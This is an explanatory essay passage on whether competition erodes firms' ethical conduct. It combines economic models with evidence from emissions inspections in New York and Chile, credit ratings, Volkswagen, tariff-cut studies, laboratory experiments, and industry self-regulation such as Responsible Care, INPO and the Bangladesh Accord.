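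When prices are fixed, the same people can also get stuck in either good or bad conduct. Suppose two doctors share 100 patients equally, and patients always prefer the laxer doctor. If both are strict, a doctor who turns lax gains 50 patients and $1,500 but writes false notes for all 100. A doctor who would give up more than $15 to avoid each false note therefore stays strict. If both are lax, a doctor who turns strict loses every patient and prevents no false notes, because the patients go to the other doctor. So two lax doctors stay lax, however much they dislike writing false notes. This is like the assurance game, with conscience taking the place of the reward for cooperating.

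The cost of care must also rise in proportion to output, but for many safeguards it doesn't. A safety test that costs $100,000 adds 50 cents a unit for a firm that sells 200,000 units, and $2 a unit once new rivals have reduced its sales to 50,000. The firm may therefore stop testing when rivals enter, even if its owner is as conscientious as before.

Other owners object to an act in itself, and mind a misleading advertisement equally whether a thousand or a million people see it. Dewatripont and Tirole find that these owners behave worse as their firms grow, because the profit from lying rises with sales but the guilt does not. Antitrust action that makes each firm sell more would therefore worsen their conduct, while entry that splits a fixed market among more firms would improve it.

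The exception closest to the trap in the previous section arises when some owners care more than others about harm to strangers. An owner who values a stranger's dollar at 40 cents might willingly lose $1.50 on each careful sale that replaced a careless one, because preventing $5 of harm is worth $2 to that owner, but hardly any firm can keep selling at a loss.

Once Dewatripont and Tirole require every firm to cover its costs, the irrelevance result no longer holds for the most ethical firms. In markets where buyers prefer lax conduct, they show that intense competition lowers every supplier's care to the level the least scrupulous one would choose, which they call a "race to the supplier ethical bottom". An industry made up only of non-profits would choose the level of care that is best for society, but under intense competition a single for-profit entrant brings all of them down to its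 level. Care that buyers, workers or investors help to pay for survives, because a careless firm gains no advantage by neglecting it.

They therefore advise protecting non-profits from intense competition with for-profit firms and weakening the profit motive within companies, for instance by changing the companies' legal form or the make-up of their boards. They would not relax competition policy in general.

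### How much of the result survives

In *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, Ponthière and Stevens (2024) think that Dewatripont and Tirole understate the importance of the exception for firms that can't cover their costs. They extend the exception to the case where buyers value care, using an example with two firms. One owner cares only about profit and chooses a care level of 1, which is what buyers are willing to pay for. The other owner cares as much about the good done to outsiders as about profit. The table measures the degree of competition by the margin that two identical firms would earn if both cared only about profit.

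| Margin of two profit-only firms | Care chosen by the ethical firm |
|---|---|
| 5.28 or more | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |

The profit-only firm spends 5 to make a unit, so the ethical firm is free of competitive pressure only where a profit-only firm could charge more than double that, which is possible in few markets.

But few owners value outsiders' welfare as highly as their own profit. If the ethical owner's weight on outsiders falls from 1 to 0.3, the same equations give a care level of about 1.27, and competition begins to lower it only when the margin is below about 0.62, an eighth of the profit-only firm's cost. The irrelevance result therefore describes mildly conscientious firms fairly well but very conscientious ones badly. This is only partly reassuring, because a mildly conscientious firm doesn't take much more care than its rival to begin with.

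Ponthière and Stevens also doubt that buyers express their full values when they shop. They cite a German study of farm animal welfare in which many people voiced moral concern but would not pay more for the product. If purchases reflect only part of buyers' concern, firms choose less care. But Ponthière and Stevens accept that the level of care still doesn't depend on competition. Dewatripont and Tirole reach nearly the same formula in an appendix, where buyers discover a firm's conduct only some of the time.

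The irrelevance result is less likely to hold if buyers know only how an industry behaves as a whole. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, argue that care then becomes a public good among the firms, because each firm pays for its own care but shares the reward with the others. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 a unit, and buyers would pay $3 more if the whole industry used it. A monopolist installs it. If two equal firms share the market and buyers judge them by their average, one firm's safeguard raises the price it can charge by only $1.50, so neither installs it. With ten firms, the price rises by only 30 cents. This is the ten-firm dilemma again, and here more competitors do make it worse.

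A different objection is that the irrelevance result can't show markets to be moral. Ponthière and Stevens point out that showing this would require a standard for how much care is enough, and a comparison with other ways of providing that care. They contrast the result with the view of Baumol, who did not want company managers to choose society's goals. He thought a responsible firm was one that did not try to undermine the rules a democracy had chosen.

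### Misconduct and the fear of fines

Both conscience and the risk of punishment restrain firms. In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) adds a regulator to a model of financial firms that can cheat their customers after the sale. The more a firm takes from each customer, the more likely it is to be caught, and a convicted firm loses a share of its profit.

In one of his numerical examples, read in dollars, each dollar that a firm gains by cheating costs the customer $5. The owner feels each dollar of that harm as a loss of 15 cents, so guilt cancels 75 cents of every dollar gained. The first cent gained by cheating is therefore worth only a quarter of a cent to the owner, and it adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of losing all profit. With a margin of 42 cents a sale, the expected loss is also a quarter of a cent, and the firm stays honest. With a margin of 20 cents, the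 firm has less to lose, and its owner does best by cheating each customer out of about 11 cents.

The gain from cheating and the guilt both grow in proportion to sales, as they do in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, so losing customers to a new rival doesn't by itself change how much a firm cheats. But a fine that takes profit takes less when margins are thin, so the effect of a new rival depends on how it changes prices. In what Thanassoulis calls mass markets, firms cut prices to win customers back, so their margins shrink and cheating grows. In niche markets, firms give up the customers who are ready to leave and charge the loyal ones more, so margins rise and cheating falls as rivals enter. His example is American credit cards, whose interest rates stayed far above the cost of funds although hundreds of banks issued them.

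He also separates misconduct that people reason about from misconduct that repels them. Drawing on psychological research, he models revulsion as a fixed cost to an owner who cheats at all, however few the victims, so a small firm in a crowded market never earns enough from cheating to offset it.

| | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass market, reasoned choice | Honest | Misconduct |
| Niche market, reasoned choice | Misconduct | Honest |
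| Mass market, revulsion | Honest | Honest |
| Niche market, revulsion | Misconduct | Honest |

With a moderate number of firms, a market where misconduct repels people can end up either honest or with widespread cheating. Thanassoulis guesses that people make a reasoned choice about pressure selling but find money laundering repellent. He calls this classification an open question, and the predictions depend on it. The predictions also hold only if enough customers don't expect the cheating. If all customers expect it and lose at least $2 for every dollar a firm gains by cheating, they distrust low prices and the market stays honest.

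Good conduct can also spread in this model. If one of two firms in a mass market becomes more ethical, it raises its price, which lets its rival raise its price too. The rival then has a bigger margin to lose, so it cheats less. This happens because the firms still have profits that a regulator can threaten.

### When buyers will pay for care

Competition can also push firms towards better conduct. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, model pairs of firms that can invest in cleaner products. A firm that succeeds can charge more than its rival; otherwise it has to share the market with an equal. Fierce competition makes sharing the market unprofitable, so firms have more reason to invest in the cleaner product.

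Suppose a successful innovation cuts a car's emissions by a fifth, and buyers will pay a quarter more for the cleaner car. With moderate research costs, the chance that a cleaner car appears is 25% if the two firms collude perfectly and 50% if they compete fully. If buyers will pay only about 5% more, the chance is about 6% under perfect collusion and about 12% under full competition. If they will pay nothing more, the chance is zero at any level of competition.

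More clean research may not reduce pollution, because competition also lowers prices, so people buy more cars. In this example, with the keener buyers, total emissions are about 8% higher under full competition than under collusion, even though cleaner cars appear twice as often. If research is cheap enough to raise the chance of success from 40% to 80%, emissions fall by about 3%.

Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction about research on the patents of 7,060 firms in the car industry, comparing the years around 2000 with those around 2010. At an average level of competition, a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's exposure to buyers with green attitudes went with 16% faster growth in clean patents relative to dirty ones. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, it was 20%. With the full set of controls, competition on its own had an effect close to zero. These results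 fit the idea that competition amplifies what buyers want, though patents don't show how much the firms' cars emit.

### How this fits the trap

In the earlier example of the $2 safeguard, suppose every owner in the market values a stranger's dollar at 40 cents. Leaving out the safeguard would gain an owner $1.50 a unit, but the harm to others would bother the owner as much as losing $2. So every owner keeps it, even if competition has pushed the price down to $12, the cost of a unit with the safeguard. They don't need a spare margin to do this, because buyers pay for the safeguard. Without it the price would be $10, but no owner is willing to undercut the others by leaving it out.

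Now an owner enters who cares only about money and sells careless units for just under $11.50. The combination of a thin margin and a careless rival puts the other owners in the trap described in the previous section. If every owner cared only about money, less competition would not make them more careful.

So softer competition mainly helps firms whose owners want to pay for care but can't afford to. The more a careless rival can produce, the more of these firms it can force to give up care. If it can supply only a tenth of the market, it sells all its output at just under $11.50, and the careful firms keep the remaining customers at $12. But the careless firm earns almost $1.50 on every unit, which gives investors a reason to help it grow.

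## Whether stiffer competition makes firms behave worse: the evidence

In theory, competition should do the most damage where the state fixes the price and customers prefer the laxer firm. Car inspection meets both conditions. In many American states and many other countries, drivers take their cars to private stations for emissions tests, and a station that fails a car annoys a paying customer. The extra pollution from a car that wrongly passes mostly harms other people. Governments collect the test results, so economists can study how stations behave when a rival is nearby.

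### Emissions tests in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 stations in New York State ran between 2007 and 2010. The state set the fee, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but most stations cared more about the repair work that loyal customers brought. Service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, roughly half of it gross margin. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year. A mechanic who wants to pass a bad car can erase the fault codes in its computer before the test or connect the tester to a healthy car of the same model.

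Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars fail, each extra rival turned a little over 1% of failures into passes. Over the four years, cars passed about 39,000 tests that they would have failed if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

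They compare the resulting pollution to that of a million extra cars, assuming that each wrongly passed car pollutes about twenty times as much as an average one. That assumption would give a figure nearer 800,000, and nobody measured the exhaust of the wrongly passed cars.

Busy neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways, so the correlation alone proves little. Stronger evidence of cheating comes from which stations and cars showed the effect. Rivals made no difference at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. They made almost no difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. An extra rival raised the pass rate of cars built before 2001 by 0.25 points but had no effect on newer cars. The rules let the older cars take the test with two of their computer's self-checks unfinished,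 but allowed newer cars only one, so erasing the codes works better on the older cars.

Bennett and colleagues also describe new stations as leading a race to the bottom, which is a stronger claim than their estimates support. With no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was 0.96 percentage points lower than an established station's. Each rival within two blocks narrowed that gap by 0.22 points, so a new station was more lenient only if it had at least five such rivals, and the average number nearby was 1.6.

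They acknowledge that they can't definitively call their results causal, because stations choose where to open.

### A second inspector in Chile

Chile comes closer to an experiment, because the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each town. Firms bid for a concession, and the winner's bid becomes its price cap, which in practice is the price it charges. Stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise, so they have no repair work to gain by being lenient.

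Between 2015 and 2024, the government let more firms into 13 local markets, mainly because car ownership had grown. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) measures the effect using over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. It tracks each car by its licence plate and compares its results at the same station before and after a rival arrived, with 49 other markets as controls.

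The share of cars passing the emissions test at the established stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so the rejection rate fell by about half. The pass rate rose by about 5 percentage points for the safety check and about 10 for the whole inspection. The rise began about six months before the new station opened, when the established firm already knew it was coming.

Nearly all of the change came with the second firm. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most stations probably already had competitors, even if none was within two blocks. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where about ten firms compete, and detected no effect.

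It is surprising that two stations cheat at all, because they share the same cars whether both are honest or both cheat, and a firm caught cheating can lose its concession. Barahona and colleagues modeled this choice. To illustrate their model with round numbers, suppose 100 cars need a test and each brings in $20. A station that cheats alone gets 67 of them, and the other drivers go to the honest station to avoid the queue. Cheating carries an expected penalty (the size of the penalty times the chance of getting it) of $6 a car.

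| A station's income | Rival honest | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | $1,000 | $660 |
| **Cheats** | $938 | $700 |

This is an assurance game, so cheating by both stations is stable even though each would prefer that both were honest. Each would cheat whatever the other did if the expected penalty were below about $5 a car, and each would be honest whatever the other did if it were above about $7. In Chile, the stations settled on cheating as soon as there were two of them.

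A station with no rival has no reason to run the risk, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Barahona and colleagues calculate that vehicle emissions are 31% higher in Santiago, and 19% higher in the rest of the country, than they would be with one operator in each market. They infer these figures by assuming that the estimated effect of entry also holds in reverse; they did not observe markets that went from several operators to one. They state the conclusion more strongly in the abstract of *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (2026), writing that giving each market to a single operator "proves effective in reducing approval rates".

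The main weakness is that only 13 markets gained a firm. The estimates also become smaller and noisier if the model leaves out each station's trend over time.

The effect on air quality is less certain. Air monitors recorded about 20% more fine particles in the markets that gained a firm. A 31% rise in vehicle emissions would explain that increase only if traffic produced about two thirds of all fine particles, and factories and home heating produce them too. The estimate comes from seven markets and has a wide margin of error, and the increase fades after two years.

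Road accidents did not rise, although more cars passed the safety check. Bad brakes, unlike pollution, are dangerous to the driver. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learn about a fault even when the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies grade companies and their bonds by the risk that the borrower won't repay. The borrower pays for the grade and wants a high one, while investors, who want an accurate one, use it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business. Then the share of ratings issued by a third agency, Fitch, rose from under a tenth in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could examine whether the two older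 agencies behaved differently where they faced more competition.

The study found that ratings rose with Fitch's market share. When that share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one company in five had a rating one step higher, for example A instead of A−. Comparing each company only with itself over time lowered the estimate to one in nine, and for individual bonds it was one in 17. Ratings also matched the market's pricing of the bonds less closely.

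The ratings became worse at predicting default, too. One test compared companies that S&P rated as speculative with those it rated as safe. The speculative companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. Only about 1% of the companies in the data defaulted within three years, however, so this comparison depends on few cases.

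Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely reason. A bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, so investors learn slowly whether its rating was accurate. An agency has reason to protect its reputation in the meantime only if it expects good profits later, and competition reduces those profits. Thanassoulis's model of fines works the same way.

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. To guard against this, Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's share in each industry from its 1995 level alone and used the prediction in place of the actual share. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries in another way and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The evidence that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore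 much weaker than the evidence that it corrupted car inspection. Neither paper covers the mortgage securities whose ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

Becker and Milbourn also cite research in which competition improved the work of share analysts, who publish forecasts about companies. Investors who use the forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon find out whether a forecast was right.

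### Volkswagen and other car makers

In 2015, the public learned that Volkswagen had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that detected an emissions test and changed how the car behaved. Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, of the Kellogg School of Management in the United States, already had data suited to studying why a car maker might cheat. The school's article *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes their research. Roadside sensors in Europe had recorded nitrogen oxide emissions from 288,350 passing vehicles between 2000 and 2012, while the European Union repeatedly tightened its limits.

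Hu and Chopra modelled the chance of misconduct from these emissions, the strictness of the limits and the competition each car faced. They measured competition by the maker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. More competition was associated with more misconduct, but each 1% tightening of the limits raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%, almost twice the effect of the two competition measures combined.

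Buyers can't check how much nitrogen oxide a car emits, and reducing these emissions tends to make the engine perform worse. Car makers reduced them mostly on expensive models, which earned enough to cover the cost, and on low-powered ones, whose buyers cared less about acceleration. This fits one of the exceptions to Dewatripont and Tirole's irrelevance result, because part of the cost of a cleaner engine is research, and that part stays the same however many cars the maker sells.

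The study is indirect evidence about Volkswagen. High emissions on the road don't show that a manufacturer meant to cheat, and Chopra himself distinguishes Volkswagen, which exploited a weakness in the tests, from companies that tried to meet the limits and failed.

Car makers can also break the rules by cooperating. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied car makers that colluded over emission controls and estimated that the additional pollution cost society between €0.73 billion and €2.51 billion. Firms that break a rule together may each expect a smaller penalty because they share the blame. Reducing competition among inspectors worked in Chile because an inspector without rivals gains nothing by passing a dirty car, but a car maker without rivals would still save money by selling one.

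### When competition went with better conduct

Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that American manufacturers took up more social programmes after tariff cuts. She identified 34 large cuts in import tariffs from 1992 onwards, which lowered the tariff from 2.6% to 1.3% on average. She matched each of 254 companies in the affected industries with a similar company in an unaffected industry, and compared how their social responsibility scores changed from the three years before the cut to the three years after.

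Before the cuts, the companies had an average of 1.75 recognised strengths, such as good employee relations or a good environmental programme. Those facing new foreign competition gained 0.3 to 0.4 more than the others, an increase of 18% to 23%.

Managers noticed the fall, though 1.3 percentage points seems small. After the cuts, the affected companies became 38% more likely to mention growing competition in their annual reports, and the matched companies only 7% more likely.

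A bigger problem is that the score counts strengths but leaves out the rating firm's separate list of concerns, because researchers doubt that subtracting one from the other gives a valid measure. A company that improved its staff benefits while dumping more waste would therefore have a higher score. The gains were also mostly in programmes for customers and employees, with less for the environment and society. Competition led companies to do more for people who could reward them for it, which may do little for people harmed by their pollution.

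Ding, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility*, also found that stronger competition went with more social responsibility across 48 countries between 2002 and 2015, especially where social norms favour fair treatment and protecting the environment.

A more recent study found that competition can benefit people outside the firm. Manuel Kathan and three colleagues describe the results in a blog post for ECGI, a European institute for research on corporate governance, and their paper was on the programme of a conference in December 2025. They also used large, unexpected cuts in American tariffs to study the effects of competition. Companies that faced more competition cut the greenhouse gases from their own production by 20% to 25% per dollar of revenue, and those from the energy they bought by 10% to 15%. Their total emissions did not rise.

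Part of the explanation is probably that burning less fuel saves money. In the notation of the $2 safeguard, c is then below zero, so a firm under pressure to cut costs will adopt the safeguard even if buyers are indifferent. We can infer little from this about safeguards that cost money. The estimate also covers a period that starts the year before the tariff cuts, which is odd if they were a surprise.

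### What the customers wanted

These results most likely differ because competition gives customers more of whatever they want. Drivers wanted a pass and borrowers wanted a high grade, while shoppers and employees rewarded companies that treated them well. In Aghion and colleagues' patent data, competition likewise strengthened the effect of buyers' green attitudes.

Comparing studies is a weak test of this idea because they also differ in what they measure. The inspection studies detect conduct that firms hide, while social responsibility scores mostly record what firms are happy to show, and the same firm could do more of both.

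Comparisons within a study are more convincing because they use the same measure for different groups of customers. Flammer found a larger effect in industries that sell to consumers, whose purchases are more sensitive to a company's reputation, than in those that sell to other businesses. In New York, the effect disappeared where customers couldn't leave or rarely did. But none of these studies varied customers' wishes at random, so some other difference between the groups could explain the results.

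Fixed prices also matter. A New York station couldn't compete by charging less, so it competed on test results. The manufacturers in Flammer's study were free to cut prices, so the irrelevance result would predict no change in their care. They improved anyway, perhaps because they couldn't match foreign rivals on cost and looked for buyers who valued something else.

### Markets in the laboratory

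In a laboratory market, experimenters can control what buyers know and how many sellers compete, which nobody can do in a real industry. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, 2015) describes laboratory markets in which sellers could offer a cheap product that took money from a third person, or a more expensive one that did no harm. In Switzerland, many buyers paid extra for the harmless product, and many sellers offered it. Adding competition among sellers had little effect on either.

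Participants in Switzerland and China showed similar concern for others outside the market, but the harmful product was more common in the Chinese markets. In both countries, buyers showed less concern for the third person than people who made a comparable choice outside a market. Being in a market seems to have weakened people's concern for others somewhat, even though stiffer competition among sellers did not.

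Bennett and colleagues cite three earlier laboratory experiments that linked competition to unethical behavior, but each reflects its designers' choices about what counts as competition and what counts as immoral.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and many co-authors (2023) tested how much those choices matter. They invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior, received 95 designs and picked 45 at random. They then randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the 45 experiments. Overall, competition made people behave slightly worse, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If moral behavior follows a bell curve, the average person under competition behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of those who weren't competing.

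The results differed widely between designs, by more than chance would produce. The true effects varied about 1.6 times as much as the typical margin of error (the standard error) of a single experiment. A rough calculation, with about 400 people in each design, suggests that competition would make people behave better in three out of ten reasonable designs. A single laboratory study, such as the one by Bartling, Weber and Yao, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

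The participants were also individuals making choices online, with no business to lose. The average effect of competition in the pooled experiments is small. In Chile, where competition threatened firms' income and customers wanted them to cheat, it halved emissions-test rejections.

| Setting | Who wanted the harmful or lax option | Effect of more competition on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests, New York | Car owners | Slightly worse |
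| Emissions tests, Chile | Car owners | Much worse with a second firm, then little change |
| Corporate credit ratings | Borrowers, who pay for the rating | Worse in one study, no change in another |
| Car makers' emissions, Europe | Buyers who wanted power and a low price | Worse, though stricter limits mattered more |
| Social programmes after US tariff cuts | Few customers or employees | Better |
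| Greenhouse gases after US tariff cuts | Few, since using less energy saves money | Better |
| Social responsibility in 48 countries | Depends on local norms | Better, most where norms favour it |
| Laboratory product markets | Buyers who wanted the cheaper product | Little change |
| 45 online experiments | Depends on the design | Slightly worse on average |

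## What firms can do without the state: repeated dealings, industry codes and agreements

Competing firms usually play the prisoner's dilemma many times, and John Nash pointed out that this is a different game from playing it once. Two companies that sell in the same market this year will probably meet there again next year, and each can decide how careful to be based on what the other did. This gives them a way out of the dilemma without any law, and some industries have added written codes or binding contracts to make it more reliable.

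### Care backed by a threat

Suppose firms A and B from the first payoff table choose again every year. Each earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if neither is. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. Each firm is careful until the other is careless, and is careless in every year after that. If both keep to this policy, each earns 3 a year. If A breaks it, A earns 5 that year and 1 in every later year.

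Which is better for A depends on how much it cares about the future. Write δ for the value today of a dollar that A will earn next year. Earning 3 every year is then worth 3/(1 − δ) today, and earning 5 once and 1 every year after that is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). So A stays careful if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. With the general payoffs, the condition is

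δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here T − R is what a firm gains in the year it breaks the arrangement, and T − P is that gain plus what the firm loses in any one later year. In the example, the gain and the yearly loss are both 2.

The threat is believable because carelessness by both firms is the equilibrium of the one-year game. Once B has turned careless for good, A can do no better than to be careless too, so neither firm has to act against its own interest to carry out the threat.

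δ depends on the interest rate and on the chance that the two firms will still be competing next year. At 10% interest, with a 20% chance each year that one of them leaves the market, δ is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, which is enough. But repetition only makes care possible. Two firms that expect each other to be careless every year will both be careless every year, and neither gains by changing alone.

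### Why the threat often fails

The calculation assumed that B notices A's carelessness within a year. If B takes k years to notice, A earns 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Years until the rival notices | Lowest δ that sustains care | Highest interest rate, if the rivalry is certain to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 15% |
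| 10 | 0.93 | 7% |

The firms with a δ of 0.73 can keep cooperating if cheating takes two years to detect, but not if it takes three. Many harms take longer than that to appear, including those from inflated bond ratings. Firms may also mistake an accident at a careful plant for carelessness, carry out their threat, and end an arrangement that nobody broke.

Having more firms makes care harder to sustain mainly when a careless firm can take the others' customers. Suppose n careful firms share a profit of $100 a year equally, and a careless firm can take all of it for one year, after which competition eliminates all profit. The lowest δ that sustains care is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. In the earlier ten-firm example, where a careless firm saves its cost but wins no customers, the threshold is only a third. The threat is still clumsy there, because the other nine can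 punish one firm only by giving up care themselves. If each firm has an independent 5% chance of lapsing in a given year, the chance that nobody lapses is 60% with ten firms and less than 1% with a hundred.

New firms entering the market weaken the threat because each careful firm then has less to lose. If they cut what each careful firm earns from 3 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

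Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both firms know which year will be their last. In that year they have no future dealings to protect, so both are careless. Because both expect this, being careful the year before earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. Real firms rarely know this date, and players in the original experiment cooperated a good deal even though they knew when it would end. But a company that expects to go bankrupt or be sold has little future business to protect, whatever its rivals plan.

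Repeated dealings also don't protect people downstream when only those people benefit from the firms' care. A firm can't deter its rivals by threatening to return to mutual carelessness, because that would make them all richer.

### A code without penalties

An industry association can address some of these problems by setting written standards of care and checking which firms meet them. American chemical companies had a strong reason to try this. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each firm's reputation depended on the worst of them.

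In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed over a hundred management practices, such as having a plan for emergencies, but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed itself once a year. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the American government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

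The companies that joined were larger and better known than non-members, as Olson's theory predicts, since they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than similar non-members. After 1990 they did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, though the difference disappeared once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between plants. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved at about the same pace as before the programme, while non-members sped up.

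The association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox conclude that a firm could use membership as cover, because outsiders could not see which members were following the codes. They add that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an association may impose on its members. Their evidence has gaps. If members reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, they would look dirtier than they were. Firms that had already made the cheap improvements would also naturally improve more slowly.

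The members may have shared only a reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up the programme. Members could therefore gain from the programme whether or not their plants got cleaner.

The evidence on accidents is more favorable than the evidence on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that joining Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every hundred plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. The difference from pollution makes sense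 because legal emissions mostly harm other people, while an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers. A firm that learns how to prevent explosions therefore has a reason to use what it learns even if nobody checks.

King and Lenox hoped that outside inspection would help, and from 2005 the association made third-party certification compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents either. Auditors can detect violations sooner, but someone still has to penalize the firms that fail an audit.

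### A code with penalties

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to inspect one another's plants. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, says INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

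James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed what holds its members to account: tough language, numerical grades, confidentiality, follow-up, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates. Insurance matters especially because the Price-Anderson Act makes all reactor owners contribute when one plant's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. The engineer and blogger Jack Devanney argues that this made the plants each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. In the notation of the ten-firm example, the law raises b, the share of the benefit from one firm's care that reaches each of the others.

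INPO can also turn to the state. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

Almost none of the conditions that weaken the threat in the repeated game applied to the nuclear utilities. The utilities were few, they expected to run the same plants for decades, and inspectors visited regularly. Government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful utility ran little risk of losing business to a cheaper rival. Care also partly paid for itself by preventing shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

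Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no plants outside it for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident.

Nine companies, many of them start-ups, are taking part in an American government pilot programme for new kinds of reactor. When Camacho wrote in April 2026, only one of them belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another said it hoped to join, and several would not commit themselves. A start-up has no older plants that an accident elsewhere could close, and it needs to keep its costs down until it sells something. Meanwhile, the NRC has justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If King and Lenox are right that the threat of the NRC is part of what makes INPO work, fewer inspections could weaken both that threat and INPO.

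After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the co-chairman of the presidential commission investigating it said the commission might propose a similar body for offshore drilling. He wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### A contract that outsiders can enforce

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Workers had warned of the danger, and managers had ordered them in anyway. Private inspection already had a poor record. Auditors had visited another factory, Tazreen Fashion, a few weeks before a fire there killed at least 117 people in November 2012.

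Within a month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Forty brands signed at first and 220 had done so by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The factories employed about two million people, half of the country's garment workers. James, Miles and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry*, list what each brand promised:

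- to make its suppliers accept independent inspections and carry out the repairs
- to let the Accord publish the inspection reports
- to pay suppliers enough to afford the repairs and operate safely
- to stop buying from any supplier that refused.

The promise to pay is the unusual one. In earlier schemes, brands would demand both safer factories and lower prices, leaving suppliers with thin margins to cover the extra cost themselves. A brand that paid more could now expect many of its rivals to do the same.

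By October 2016 engineers had inspected 1,551 factories. They had found nearly 120,000 defects and confirmed that factories had repaired over 60,000 of them. The Accord had issued warnings to 472 suppliers, and brands had stopped buying from 41. Repairs often ran far behind their deadlines.

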